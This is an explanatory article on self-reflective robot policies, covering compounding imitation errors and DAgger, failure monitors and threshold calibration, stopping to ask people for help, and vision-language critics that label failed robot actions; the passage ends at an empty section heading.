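# Self-reflective policy learning: how robots are trained to monitor, judge and correct their own actions

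## Why robots need to be taught to correct themselves

A self-reflective policy is a robot controller trained to notice that an action is failing, work out what went wrong, and act differently, either at once or on a later attempt. Many robot controllers learn from recordings of people doing a task well. These recordings contain few mishaps and even fewer recoveries, so a controller can perform a task reliably from a tidy starting scene but have no useful response after knocking something over. Research on self-reflective policies aims to teach controllers to recover from such mishaps.

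Suppose a robot arm is told to put a bowl in a drawer. The gripper closes on the rim and lifts the bowl, but then drops it, and the bowl lands tipped over on the counter beside the open drawer. Nothing has broken, and a person would pick the bowl up again without much thought. A controller that carries on as planned will move the empty gripper over the drawer, open its fingers and push the drawer shut.

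*LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure like this from an ordinary change in the scene. The robot's own action must have caused the state, the goal must still be unmet, and the robot must be unable to reach it by carrying on as before, but able to reach it through some other sequence of actions. Recovery means completing the original task from such a state. The paper gives a bowl displaced by a failed grasp as an example of the third of four levels of difficulty, at which the robot has to restore an object before it can resume the task. Present models do far worse from such states than from a clean start.

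### How a robot learns what to do

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated space, such as a robot arm or a household robot. Its policy is the learned function that maps what it observes to what it does next. In imitation learning, an expert (often a person steering the robot by remote control) demonstrates the task, and the policy learns to reproduce the expert's action in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction of the expert's action from an observation, such as a camera image. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the outcome, called a reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more. Imitation is attractive in practice because showing a robot how to grasp is simple, while writing a reward that produces a good grasp is hard, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024)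 explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A VLA usually predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out before the policy processes new images. Chunks give a large, slow model time to compute, but the robot can't respond to changes partway through one. If a bowl slips during the second action, the robot still carries out the remaining actions, which were planned for the bowl's old position. *ForkCast* (2026), a paper on recovery for VLA policies, lists this weakness among the reasons such policies perform worse outside familiar conditions.

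### How small errors compound

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, whereas the outputs of most machine learning models don't affect their later inputs. One poor action can therefore lead to a camera view that appears in no demonstration, where the next action is likely to be worse. Covariate shift is the mismatch between the states in a policy's training data and the states its own errors lead it into.

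Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much damage it can do. Let a task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an attempt. Suppose the learned policy π disagrees with the expert π* with probability ε, measured in the states the expert visits. Then

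J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The bound grows with T² because a policy has T chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can take it into unfamiliar states where it may get every remaining step wrong. If a policy errs once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001) and each attempt lasts 100 steps (T = 100), it will make a mistake in roughly one attempt in ten. If each mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, the expected extra cost can reach 10, a tenth of the worst possible total. Many tasks will fall well below this upper bound, but on some problems the extra cost of cloning does grow quadratically with T.

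Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the recordings.
2. The learned policy runs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels every state the policy visited with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The new examples join the old ones, a fresh policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

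When the learner drops the bowl, then, the tipped bowl enters the training set together with the expert's response to it. For a policy whose error rate is ε on the states that it visits itself, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

Here u is the most that any one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the same ε and T, the extra cost is at most 0.1u. If the expert could always recover at a cost of 5, this limit would be 0.5 instead of 10.

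The bound depends on u, which is small only where mistakes can be undone. If a bowl tips onto its side on the counter, the robot needs a few extra steps to recover. If a china bowl falls on a tiled floor, all the remaining steps are lost, u rises towards T, and the bound climbs back to 10. Because u is a maximum over the states the learner reaches, a single irreversible action within its reach is enough to spoil the guarantee. The two bounds also use different values of ε, since the first refers to errors on the expert's states and the second to errors on the learner's own states. An error rate of one in a thousand is harder to achieve among tipped bowls than among upright ones. DAgger's full guarantee uses the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, adds a constant, and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

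In practice DAgger needed far fewer rounds than the theory might suggest. Ross and his co-authors trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a floating track in a racing game. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.* the cloned controller often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped from a good distance away, so the data held no example of what to do right next to one.

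Foster, Block and Misra later traced part of the quadratic growth to how earlier work trained and analysed the policy. If the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, and training penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, then it can learn from recordings of a deterministic expert alone with a performance gap that grows only linearly in T. They also proved that querying the expert during learning cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the class of policies.

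These favourable results do not carry over to robots, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains. They depend on matching the expert's choice exactly most of the time, which is possible with chess moves but not with joint angles, where a prediction is always slightly off. The paper constructs control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert behaves smoothly, and shows that the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator still grows exponentially with the length of the task. In one simulation of such a system, sending no commands ended up doing better than every learned policy. If the system is unstable to begin with, no method that only watches the expert can avoid this exponential growth.

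Robots can be trained to avoid compounding errors without an expert on call. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback. When it is not, adding noise to the expert's movements during demonstrations prevents this growth, because the recordings then include the expert's small corrections. Both results assume that the expert returns to course after a modest disturbance, which is another way of requiring u to be small.

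The result on chunks appears to conflict with a finding by Liu and colleagues, who varied chunk length from 4 to 32 actions and saw recovery become less frequent as chunks grew. The two results probably concern different errors. A chunk stops a policy from reacting badly to its own tiny deviations, but also from reacting to a bowl that has just fallen. Proofs about small deviations are therefore weak evidence of how a policy will handle a fallen bowl.

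DAgger is still in use. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) builds on it to generate recovery examples around the errors a policy tends to make. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes earlier variants, most of which try to reduce the expert's work. SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger use the expert more selectively, while DART perturbs the expert's demonstrations. This matters because, as *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes, a human expert has to keep watching the robot and stepping in. If the robot could do some of the watching and correcting itself, the expert would have less to do, but this would mean relying on the robot's judgement in the states its training covers least.

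### Three jobs and four moments

An expert who stands over a robot does several things at once, and a self-reflective system has to do them separately.

Monitoring means detecting, during an attempt, that it is failing or likely to fail, and the component that signals this is called a monitor. In the bowl example, a monitor might detect that the gripper has closed further than it could if it were holding the rim. Critique means judging an action or an attempt, and the component that does this is called a critic. Its output can be an explanation ("the grip was too near the edge, and the bowl is now on its side"), a label such as "failed", or a score. Correction is the change in behaviour that follows. Here, the robot would reach for the bowl where it now lies, grip it more firmly, and go back to the drawer.

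Monitoring, judging and correcting can each fail while the other two work. Detecting a failure quickly is of little use if the critic misidentifies its cause, and a correct diagnosis does not help an arm that has never learned to pick up a bowl lying on its side. Because the overall success rate combines all three skills, it can hide a weakness or a strength in any one of them.

Correction can also happen at different times. Before the robot acts, a critic can reject a proposed grasp while the bowl is still safely on the counter, but it must rely on a prediction. During an attempt, the robot can detect the slip and respond, but too late to prevent it. On the next attempt, it can use a stored note or an adjusted plan to hold the bowl differently from the start. Retraining on the episode changes the policy's parameters, so the robot no longer needs a note or a supervisor to apply the lesson.

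*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts and its policy stays fixed, and a slow loop of hours to months, in which accumulated experience updates the system. The difference matters to someone overseeing a robot because a bad correction in the fast loop spoils one attempt, while a bad update in the slow loop affects every attempt until someone finds it. Many systems avoid the slow loop by adding a monitor or critic to a base policy (the policy that does the task) and leaving the base policy frozen, with its parameters unchanged.

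Nguyen and colleagues also point out that correcting mistakes is harder for robots than for software, because a program that fails often receives an error message, while a robot has to infer from its own cameras and sensors that the bowl is no longer in its hand.

### Where the idea came from

Engineers have long built feedback into robots. The idea that a robot might describe its own failure and reason about it is newer, and grew out of using language models as planners. One such planner, SayCan, chose each step from a library of trained skills by combining a language model's suggestions with estimates of what the robot could do. It then continued without checking whether the step had worked.

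*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) removed that assumption. After each skill, the system added a line of text to the planner's prompt on whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view, so the language model could retry or replan without further training. Over 120 trials on a robot in an office kitchen, success rose from 30.8% with SayCan to 60.4%. On drawer tasks in which people deliberately disrupted the robot, success rose from 0% to 44.4%. The survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits *Inner Monologue* as the first system to put language models in a continuous feedback loop of this kind.

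However, the robot did not do all of its own judging. In the kitchen, people described which objects were present. The learned success detector also made mistakes. When it missed a success, the robot retried needlessly, and when it falsely reported one, the planner worked from incorrect information about the room. Sometimes the language model proposed using objects that were not there, despite the feedback.

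Two papers from March 2023 developed the idea in software. In one of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language-model agent wrote a short reflection after each failed trial and read it before the next, with no change to the model's weights. The agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Without reflections, the same agent stopped improving after six or seven trials. One of its common errors was to proceed as though it held an item that it had never picked up, much like the robot with the empty gripper over the drawer. Reflection removed almost all such cases. But a simple hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent got the same result from the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions in all, and the environment reset itself after each trial. A kitchen does not reset itself,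 so a robot that tips over a bowl on its first attempt starts its second with the bowl on its side.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used the same language model to draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. Across seven tasks, the revisions improved results by about 20 percentage points on average. In mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, because the model could not reliably detect errors in its answers. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points. The models are old now, but the experiment separates the ability to find a mistake from the ability to repair it. The model could often repair a mistake once it had been identified, but had more difficulty finding it.

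The same year, *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) again applied explanation to robots. Its system summarised a robot's images, sounds and internal readings in text, then used a language model to work out what had gone wrong and how to correct it. In one case, the robot reached a stove burner with an empty gripper, and the system traced the failure to a pot of water the robot had dropped eight seconds earlier. Sound helped the system detect such drops, and its explanations were around 20% less accurate without sound.

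In simulated execution failures, correction plans succeeded 79.1% of the time when the planner received an explanation of the failure and 41.9% when it did not. The explanations therefore helped, at least under favourable conditions. The researchers had planted the failures by hand, the simulator reported the identity and state of every object correctly, and the analysis began only after the attempt was over. The corrections were also sequences of ready-made actions such as "pick up" and "toggle on", so the planner could send the robot back for the pot but could not improve the grip that had dropped it.

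## Detecting a failure while it is happening

The REFLECT system could trace an empty gripper back to a dropped pot because it had a recording of the whole attempt. A monitor has to judge an attempt before it ends. When the gripper starts to slip on the bowl's rim, the robot may still lift the bowl cleanly, or it may tip it over. Most monitors therefore keep a running score of how badly an attempt seems to be going and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. They differ mainly in what they compute the score from.

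### The policy's internal features

Before a VLA produces a movement, it turns its camera images and instruction into long lists of numbers called internal features. *SAFE* (2025) tests whether these features already show that an attempt is going wrong. When the robot dropped a pot halfway through one simulated task, the VLA's features moved into a region that *SAFE* calls the "failure zone". Features from failures on quite different tasks ended up in the same region.

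The detector is a network of one or two layers that turns the features from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. It is trained on successful and failed attempts labeled only by outcome, so nobody has to mark the moment when an attempt went wrong. It adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

The main drawback is that the detector needs failed attempts to train on. For its real-robot experiments, SAFE collected 30 successful and 30 failed attempts on each of 13 tasks. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) trained a similar predictor on roughly 8,000 to 20,000 simulated attempts per policy. Outcome labels are also crude. The careful approach before a slip is labeled "failed" along with the slip, so a detector can lower its training error by learning which scenes tend to end badly. This helps it predict failure but doesn't teach it to notice that a bowl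 has moved.

A monitor needs no failure data if it scores how far the current features or images lie from those of normal operation and treats a large distance as a warning. This works poorly for generalist policies, which often succeed in scenes they haven't encountered before. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) tested two such detectors, which raised false alarms in 42% and 46% of successful attempts.

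### Disagreement between planned actions

Many policies plan a chunk of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this overlap in a monitor that draws many possible plans at each step and measures how much the distribution of planned actions has changed since the previous step. A sudden change suggests that the policy is behaving erratically. Drawing so many plans takes a lot of computation. The original version drew 256 at a time from a small policy, and the SAFE team found that drawing even 10 made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

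This signal also cannot detect failures in which the robot's actions remain consistent. For example, a robot might carry its empty gripper smoothly to the drawer, open its fingers and push the drawer shut.

*RESETTLE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs one policy twice on the same images and instruction, with different random noise, and scores how far apart the two resulting action chunks are. Large disagreements were more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. But a competent policy may also produce different plans, such as reaching for the left rim of a bowl in one sample and the right rim in the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is a sign of unstable action selection and doesn't test whether an action is feasible or correct.

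Römer and colleagues try to separate harmless variety from ignorance by comparing two models. They fine-tune one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. Where the data show two good ways to grasp a bowl, both copies should learn both ways. Where the data show little, the copies have nothing to make them agree. The policies in question use flow matching, which starts from random noise and moves it step by step towards an action. For two idealised models of this kind, the team proves that

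D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] · E‖u₁(x_s) − u₂(x_s)‖² ds.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two models' distributions over actions are. The variable s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished action), x_s is the partly formed action as the first model produces it, and u₁ and u₂ are the directions in which the two models would move it next. The weight s/(1 − s) grows with s, so disagreements between the models count more the later they occur. For trained networks the formula is approximate, and the monitor computes it as a sum over about four to ten steps.

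On the real robot, running two models took 1.53 times as long as running one, and running four took 2.48 times as long. The method depends on the models making different mistakes, but they come from the same pretrained policy and the same data, so they can agree even when they are wrong.

### Estimated progress

A policy can act consistently and still fail, so Agia and colleagues add a second detector to their monitor, Sentinel. This detector is a vision-language model that looks at the attempt so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. A learned value function can also estimate progress by predicting how well the attempt will go from the current state. Landeg and Tambe describe an earlier system, Bellman-Guided Retrials, which learned a value function from demonstrations and had the robot try a different approach when progress stalled.

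Lack of progress is good evidence of failure, since stuck robots rarely free themselves. When Landeg and Tambe doubled the time allowed on ten long household tasks in simulation, the success rates of three VLAs rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. However, a stall takes time to become apparent, and using a large vision-language model to detect it adds more delay. A value function learned from demonstrations is quicker, but demonstrations include few mishaps such as a tipped bowl, so its estimate of how far the robot is from finishing may be wrong after one. Agia and colleagues also warn that erratic behaviour and stalled progress may not cover every kind of failure.

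### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

SAFE compared many of these signals on simulated tasks, some of which were held out of the detector's training. It used ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Signal | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summing a score for each step | 81.4% | 78.0% |
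| SAFE, with a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance from the features of past successes and failures | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Change between consecutive plans, one sample each | 74.2% | 73.7% |
| Change between consecutive plans, ten samples each | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| Lowest probability the VLA gave to any part of its output | 55.8% | 61.6% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable, because the two on consecutive plans leave out OpenVLA, which plans one action at a time, and the last covers only the two policies that output actions as tokens. The averages also combine very different results. With ten samples, the consistency signal beat every other method on unseen tasks for one VLA, at 85.3%, but did slightly worse than guessing for another, at 47.9%. A monitor that works well on one policy may therefore not work as well on a new one.

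SAFE scores only a few points lower on unseen tasks than on the tasks it was trained on. This is a mild test, however, because the unseen tasks (3 of 10 in one simulator and 1 of 4 in another) involved the same robot and similar surroundings. SAFE leaves open whether a detector would carry over from one robot body to another, or from simulation to a real robot.

ROC-AUC covers all thresholds, but a working robot has to use a single threshold. Römer and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm. The monitor that compares two models scored 79% on simulated household tasks with altered scenes, 73% on a real robot with unfamiliar objects in the background, and 64% on a simpler pushing task. Its overall average of 72% was 8 percentage points above the best alternative. It raised no alarm on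 81% of successful attempts, which implies that it caught only about 63% of failures.

How early the alarm comes matters as much as whether it comes. The SAFE team asked people to mark when each failed attempt had gone wrong or needed help, and found that the detector could sometimes raise its alarm before that point. But in their two examples of failure on the real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper. In two simulated examples, it came after the robot had missed its grasp and moved on to placing the object. An alarm that late can prevent further damage, but it can't prevent a drop that has already happened. Römer and colleagues also used a score that gives more credit for earlier alarms, which lowered their result from 72% to 60%.

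### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more failures and also interrupts more attempts that would have succeeded. The second problem is easy to underestimate, because a monitor checks many times during one attempt. Suppose each check on a good attempt has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If there are 50 checks and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

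To bring the share of good attempts interrupted down to 5%, the false-alarm rate per check would have to be about 0.1%. Real checks are not independent, because two camera images taken half a second apart look much the same. False alarms therefore tend to cluster in a few attempts, so that share is usually below 39%, though still well above 1%.

RESETTLE triggers only when the disagreement score exceeds a threshold at two decisions in a row. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on training data, so about 5% of ordinary decisions exceed it. Over 50 independent decisions, a rule that triggered on a single high score would interrupt 92% of good attempts, while the two-in-a-row rule would interrupt about 11%. The two-in-a-row rule helps less when high scores cluster, because one high score then makes another more likely.

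RESETTLE can tolerate such a rate because it makes only one corrective movement before the policy takes over again. Chen and colleagues tested three policies on a large set of altered scenes, and RESETTLE raised the strongest policy's overall success rate from 80.2% to 84.6%. Under altered lighting, that policy's success rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%, so unnecessary corrections did little harm there. These figures measure the combined effect of the monitor and the correction, not how often the monitor was right.

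Other responses cost more. Landeg and Tambe's robot backs up along its recent path after an alarm, which can ruin a good attempt. They work out the balance as follows. If a policy normally succeeds in a share S of attempts and fails in a share F, and the intervention rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS.

One policy succeeded in 99.2% of attempts on a set of simple tasks, so spoiling 1% of its successes would outweigh rescuing every failure. A better policy has fewer failures to rescue, so its failure detector must raise fewer false alarms to be useful. Landeg and Tambe ended up with thresholds between 0.90 and 0.99 on the predicted probability of failure.

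### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the false-alarm rate for a whole attempt stays within a chosen limit. A simple version takes 19 successful attempts that the monitor was not trained on and sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any of them. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to 20th among the 20 attempts. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of ranking first and triggering a false alarm.

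The calculation uses the peak of each attempt, so it doesn't matter how many checks there were or whether they were independent. It also doesn't matter how good the monitor is. With n attempts and a limit of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The fewer the attempts, the higher the lowest limit that can be guaranteed. Römer and colleagues calibrated on 10 successful attempts per real-world task, for which the lowest limit this simple version can guarantee is 1 in 11, about 9%.

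SAFE uses a version in which the threshold varies over time, which suits a score that naturally builds up during an attempt. If s_t is the score at time t, μ_t is an average for that time and h_t is a margin, then a new successful attempt satisfies

s_t < μ_t + h_t at every time t, with probability at least 1 − α.

This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it while missing every failure. It is also an average over attempts, so the false-alarm rate can stay within a 5% limit overall but be 1% on one task and 15% on another.

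Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that the new attempt comes from the same conditions as the calibration attempts, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions, where a robot most needs its monitor. If the camera is moved, for example, the scores of good attempts may all rise, and the robot will keep stopping for no reason. Scores may also fall, so that failures stay below the threshold and go undetected. SAFE calibrates on tasks that the detector has seen and then tests on tasks that it hasn't, where the formal guarantee no longer applies and the only evidence that the detector works is the measured results.

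### Stopping to ask a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop and wait for help. A false alarm then interrupts the attempt instead of ruining it, provided the task can be paused, which isn't the case when the robot is halfway through pouring from a kettle. Much of the burden falls on the person who has to come and check. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts and its monitor catches 8 of the 10 failures. If the monitor also raises false alarms in 39% of the successful attempts, the robot stops about 35 times unnecessarily, and the person finds a real problem less than one time in five. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, there are only four or five false alarms alongside the eight real ones.

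A robot from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) works in this way, according to the press release *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (idw, November 2026). "If the robot isn't sure what to do, it simply stops," says Ralf Römer, who leads the work with Angela Schoellig. A researcher then guides the robot through the unfamiliar movement, and the team retrains it on the situations where it was unsure. Römer says this reduces training by up to 20%. Each new skill goes into an adapter, a small set of added parameters, so learning it does not overwrite older skills.

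The uncertainty estimate most likely comes from the paper by Römer and colleagues on comparing two models, which Schoellig also co-wrote. The adapters probably come from *CLARE* (2026), a method for continual learning in VLAs. The experiments in the first paper differ from the robot's setup in the release, though. Römer and colleagues test failure detection and retraining separately. For retraining, they measure uncertainty in a set of possible starting scenes, favour the tasks where it is highest, and ask a person for a complete demonstration from the most uncertain scene. The robot does not choose these demonstrations by stopping partway through a task.

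With 150 demonstrations across three real tasks, this raised average success to 47%, against 39% for the best alternative. The other methods needed at least 30 more demonstrations to catch up, if they caught up at all. The release's figure of "up to 20%" may come from this result, since 30 is a fifth of 150, but "up to" doesn't quite match "at least". The method reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but a robot that succeeds about half the time still needs close supervision.

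*RECALL* (2026) comes closer to the arrangement in the release. It collected demonstrations from the uncertain states that a VLA reached during its own attempts, and these improved the policy more than demonstrations collected without using uncertainty as a guide. Demonstrations from only the first uncertain state in each attempt worked as well as demonstrations from all of them. A person may therefore need to step in only once per attempt, which makes stopping at the first sign of uncertainty a reasonable way to gather data as well as a precaution.

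A robot that only stops leaves the person to work out what is wrong. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CollabVLA*, trained a VLA to describe its difficulty in words. At each decision, the model first writes a short reflection on what it sees, and a small classifier uses the reflection to determine whether to ask for help. If not, the robot carries on. If so, the person sees the reflection and types a reply, which the system adds to the instruction before running the model again to choose an action.

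To teach the model when to ask, the researchers combined some real failures with difficult cases they made up. They shuffled camera frames, added look-alike objects and altered the recorded actions or goals, and a language model wrote suitable reflections. In one case, the robot faces two similar cans and the instruction doesn't make clear which one the person wants. How well the robot judges when to ask depends on how closely these cases resemble the problems it meets in use. It also depends on the accuracy of the reflections. If the model describes a failed grasp as a success, the classifier gets no sign that the robot should ask. In the simulated tests, another language model played the person helping, using a script that described the scene and the goal. Real bystanders are slower to reply and may not know what the robot is supposed to be doing.

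Even a good answer fixes only some failures. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failures of two VLAs on 74 simulated household instructions. In about half of the failures, the policy had misunderstood the task, for example by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls. In nearly a quarter it misidentified the object, and in a few it abandoned a later step. In the remaining 22% to 23% it had the right object and plan but moved too far, too little or too weakly.

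The help that Kwon and colleagues tested worked only for this last group of failures. It was a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds", which their system converts into a small adjustment to the robot's movements. After they moved a real robot's base, one such sentence for each run of ten trials raised success at picking and placing familiar objects from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero. For the other failures, they conclude that the robot should ask which object or what plan the person has in mind.

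A robot that has misunderstood its instruction may reach for the wrong bowl without pausing to ask. There is some evidence that monitors can detect such misunderstandings. When Römer and colleagues changed the wording of instructions further from the original, the disagreement between their two models rose as success fell. However, comparing two models will not reveal a misreading they share. Both might, for example, take "the middle bowl" to mean the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the middle of the row on the table, as the policies in Kwon and colleagues' study did.

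## Judging and explaining what went wrong

An alarm marks an attempt as likely to fail but doesn't identify the mistake. To learn from the attempt later, the robot needs at least a correct label for it. Most of the recent critics that make these judgements are vision-language models.

### Turning a vision-language model into a critic

A critic of this kind receives the task instruction and some images of the attempt. It returns an outcome, often with a type of failure and a short explanation. A general-purpose model can do this with a written prompt and no extra training. For better answers, developers usually fine-tune a model on attempts paired with correct answers.

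*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) arranges camera images in a grid, with a row for each camera and a column for each key moment. Moments that haven't happened yet are left blank. The model is asked whether the current step, such as picking up a cube, succeeded. It answers yes or no, and if the answer is no, it adds a reason, for example that the gripper rotated to the wrong angle.

Training such a model requires many examples of failure, which most robot datasets lack. Duan and colleagues generated theirs in simulation with FailGen, a program that alters successful demonstrations so that they fail. It can leave the gripper open, loosen its grip after the lift, shift or rotate the hand, skip a rotation, reorder the steps or switch the target object. Because FailGen records what it changed, it can supply the correct explanation for each failure without extra work. This produced 49,000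 image-question pairs across 79 tasks.

The larger AHA model correctly judged the outcome in 70% of questions about ten new tasks in the same simulator. It scored 100% on failures FailGen produced in a second simulator, but this test was easy, since GPT-4o scored 97% with five examples in its prompt. On real failures from the REFLECT project, AHA scored 64% and GPT-4o 57%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that AHA's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data.

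In *RoboFAC*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 9,440 failed attempts. They produced 8,960 in simulation by inserting faulty code into a working controller, and the other 480 by steering a real arm. Using only simulated attempts, they trained a model to answer eight kinds of question, including where the failure began and how to correct it. On real videos it averaged 69% across all the questions, against 66% for GPT-4o, but general-purpose models were slightly better at judging whether the attempt had failed.

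The ViFailback dataset contains 5,202 attempts, all recorded on a real two-armed robot, of which 4,545 failed (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, 2025). Annotators drew arrows, crosshairs and other symbols on the images to show how the robot should have moved. A language model turned these symbols into written explanations, which people then checked.

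After fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at identifying the step where the failure began rose from 10% to 93%, and its accuracy at identifying the type of failure rose from 37% to 91%. However, most of the test tasks also appeared in training, and all the attempts came from the same kind of robot.

Real video looks more realistic than a simulator, but the mistakes in it may still be staged. In ViFailback, people steered the robot in 4,995 of the 5,202 attempts, and a policy controlled it in the other 207. Since 87% of the attempts failed, many of the failures were probably deliberate, and a person who misses a bowl on purpose may not miss it the way a policy does.

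### Judging an action against its intent

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the individual actions of a policy to study the mistakes it made while attempting 12 sets of robot tasks. The policy was GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled robots by writing numerical commands, such as target positions for the hand.

A single action rarely completes a task, so the task instruction is a poor standard for judging an action. If a robot's hand stops just above a bowl with its fingers open, the action succeeded if it was meant to approach the bowl but failed if it was meant to grasp it. Du and colleagues therefore required the policy to state a local intent with every command, which is a short description of what that action should achieve. The software rejected any command without one. GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of 76 tasks both with and without this requirement.

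The critic receives the instruction, the local intent, the command and images from before and after the action. For a grasp, it also receives images of the lift that follows, because closed fingers may be holding nothing. It labels the action achieved, failed, partial or unverifiable. If the action failed, the critic adds a brief reason and one of seven failure types:

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
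| Grasp | The bowl stays on the table when the hand lifts |
| Alignment | A plug ends up beside its socket |
| Interference | The forearm knocks over a nearby stack |
| Effect | A scraper touches its target but removes nothing |
| Incomplete motion | The fingers stay closed after a command to open |
| Choice | The robot presses key 7 when its stated intent was key 3 |
| Unresolved | The action failed, but the images don't show why |

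If the task calls for key 3 but the policy states that it will press key 7 and does so, the action counts as achieved. The critic therefore can't detect a misread instruction from the action label alone. It can, however, detect some mistakes that the policy overlooks. In nearly a tenth of grasp failures, the gripper was already empty when the policy issued the command.

To test the critic, human annotators labeled 400 actions, of which 264 had failed. GPT-6 Astra, now acting as the critic, matched their outcome labels for 79.25% of all the actions and their failure-type labels for 80.68% of the failed ones. The annotators then reviewed the disagreements and accepted most of the critic's answers, which raised agreement above 90% on both measures. The original figures are safer to rely on, because reviewing only the disagreements can raise agreement but not lower it.

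Even 79.25% is only 13.25 percentage points above the 66% that a critic would have scored by labeling every action "failed". In the published figures, GPT-6 Astra got 285 actions completely right, including 213 failures with the correct type. The other 72 must be successes, so it must have recognized 72 of the 136 successes. Its outcome score then implies that it recognized 245 of the 264 failures.

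That gives it a balanced accuracy of

(245/264 + 72/136) / 2 ≈ 73%.

A critic that always gives the same answer scores 50% on this measure, whatever the mix of successes and failures. GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, scored higher, at about 77%, although its ordinary accuracy was lower, at 74.5%. It recognised fewer failures (183) but many more successes (115).

GPT-6 Astra was judging its own actions, so Du and colleagues checked whether it was too lenient. It labeled only 19 of the 264 failures "achieved", while the other proprietary models in this check did so for 71 to 81. If anything, it was too strict, since it missed nearly half of the successes.

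When the researchers removed the local intent, the critic's accuracy fell to 25.25% on outcomes and 25.00% on failure types, because it labeled most actions "unverifiable". This fits the argument that an action is ambiguous without its intent. However, the critic's prompt includes an instruction to use that label when the intent is missing. Unless the researchers changed the prompt for this test, part of the drop comes from that instruction. Requiring the critic to choose between success and failure would give a clearer measure of how much the intent helps.

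Du and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, on 12,844 actions labeled by GPT-6 Astra. Its accuracy rose from 32.58% to 74.24% on failure types and from 52.5% to 76.25% on outcomes. Judging the 400 test actions cost $0.79 with the fine-tuned model, compared with $26.06 with GPT-6 Astra. The training and test actions came from different attempts but the same policy and sets of tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the model would judge another robot's actions. Like GPT-6 Astra, the model was too strict, recognising 87% of failures but only 55% of successes.

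### Returning the critique to the robot

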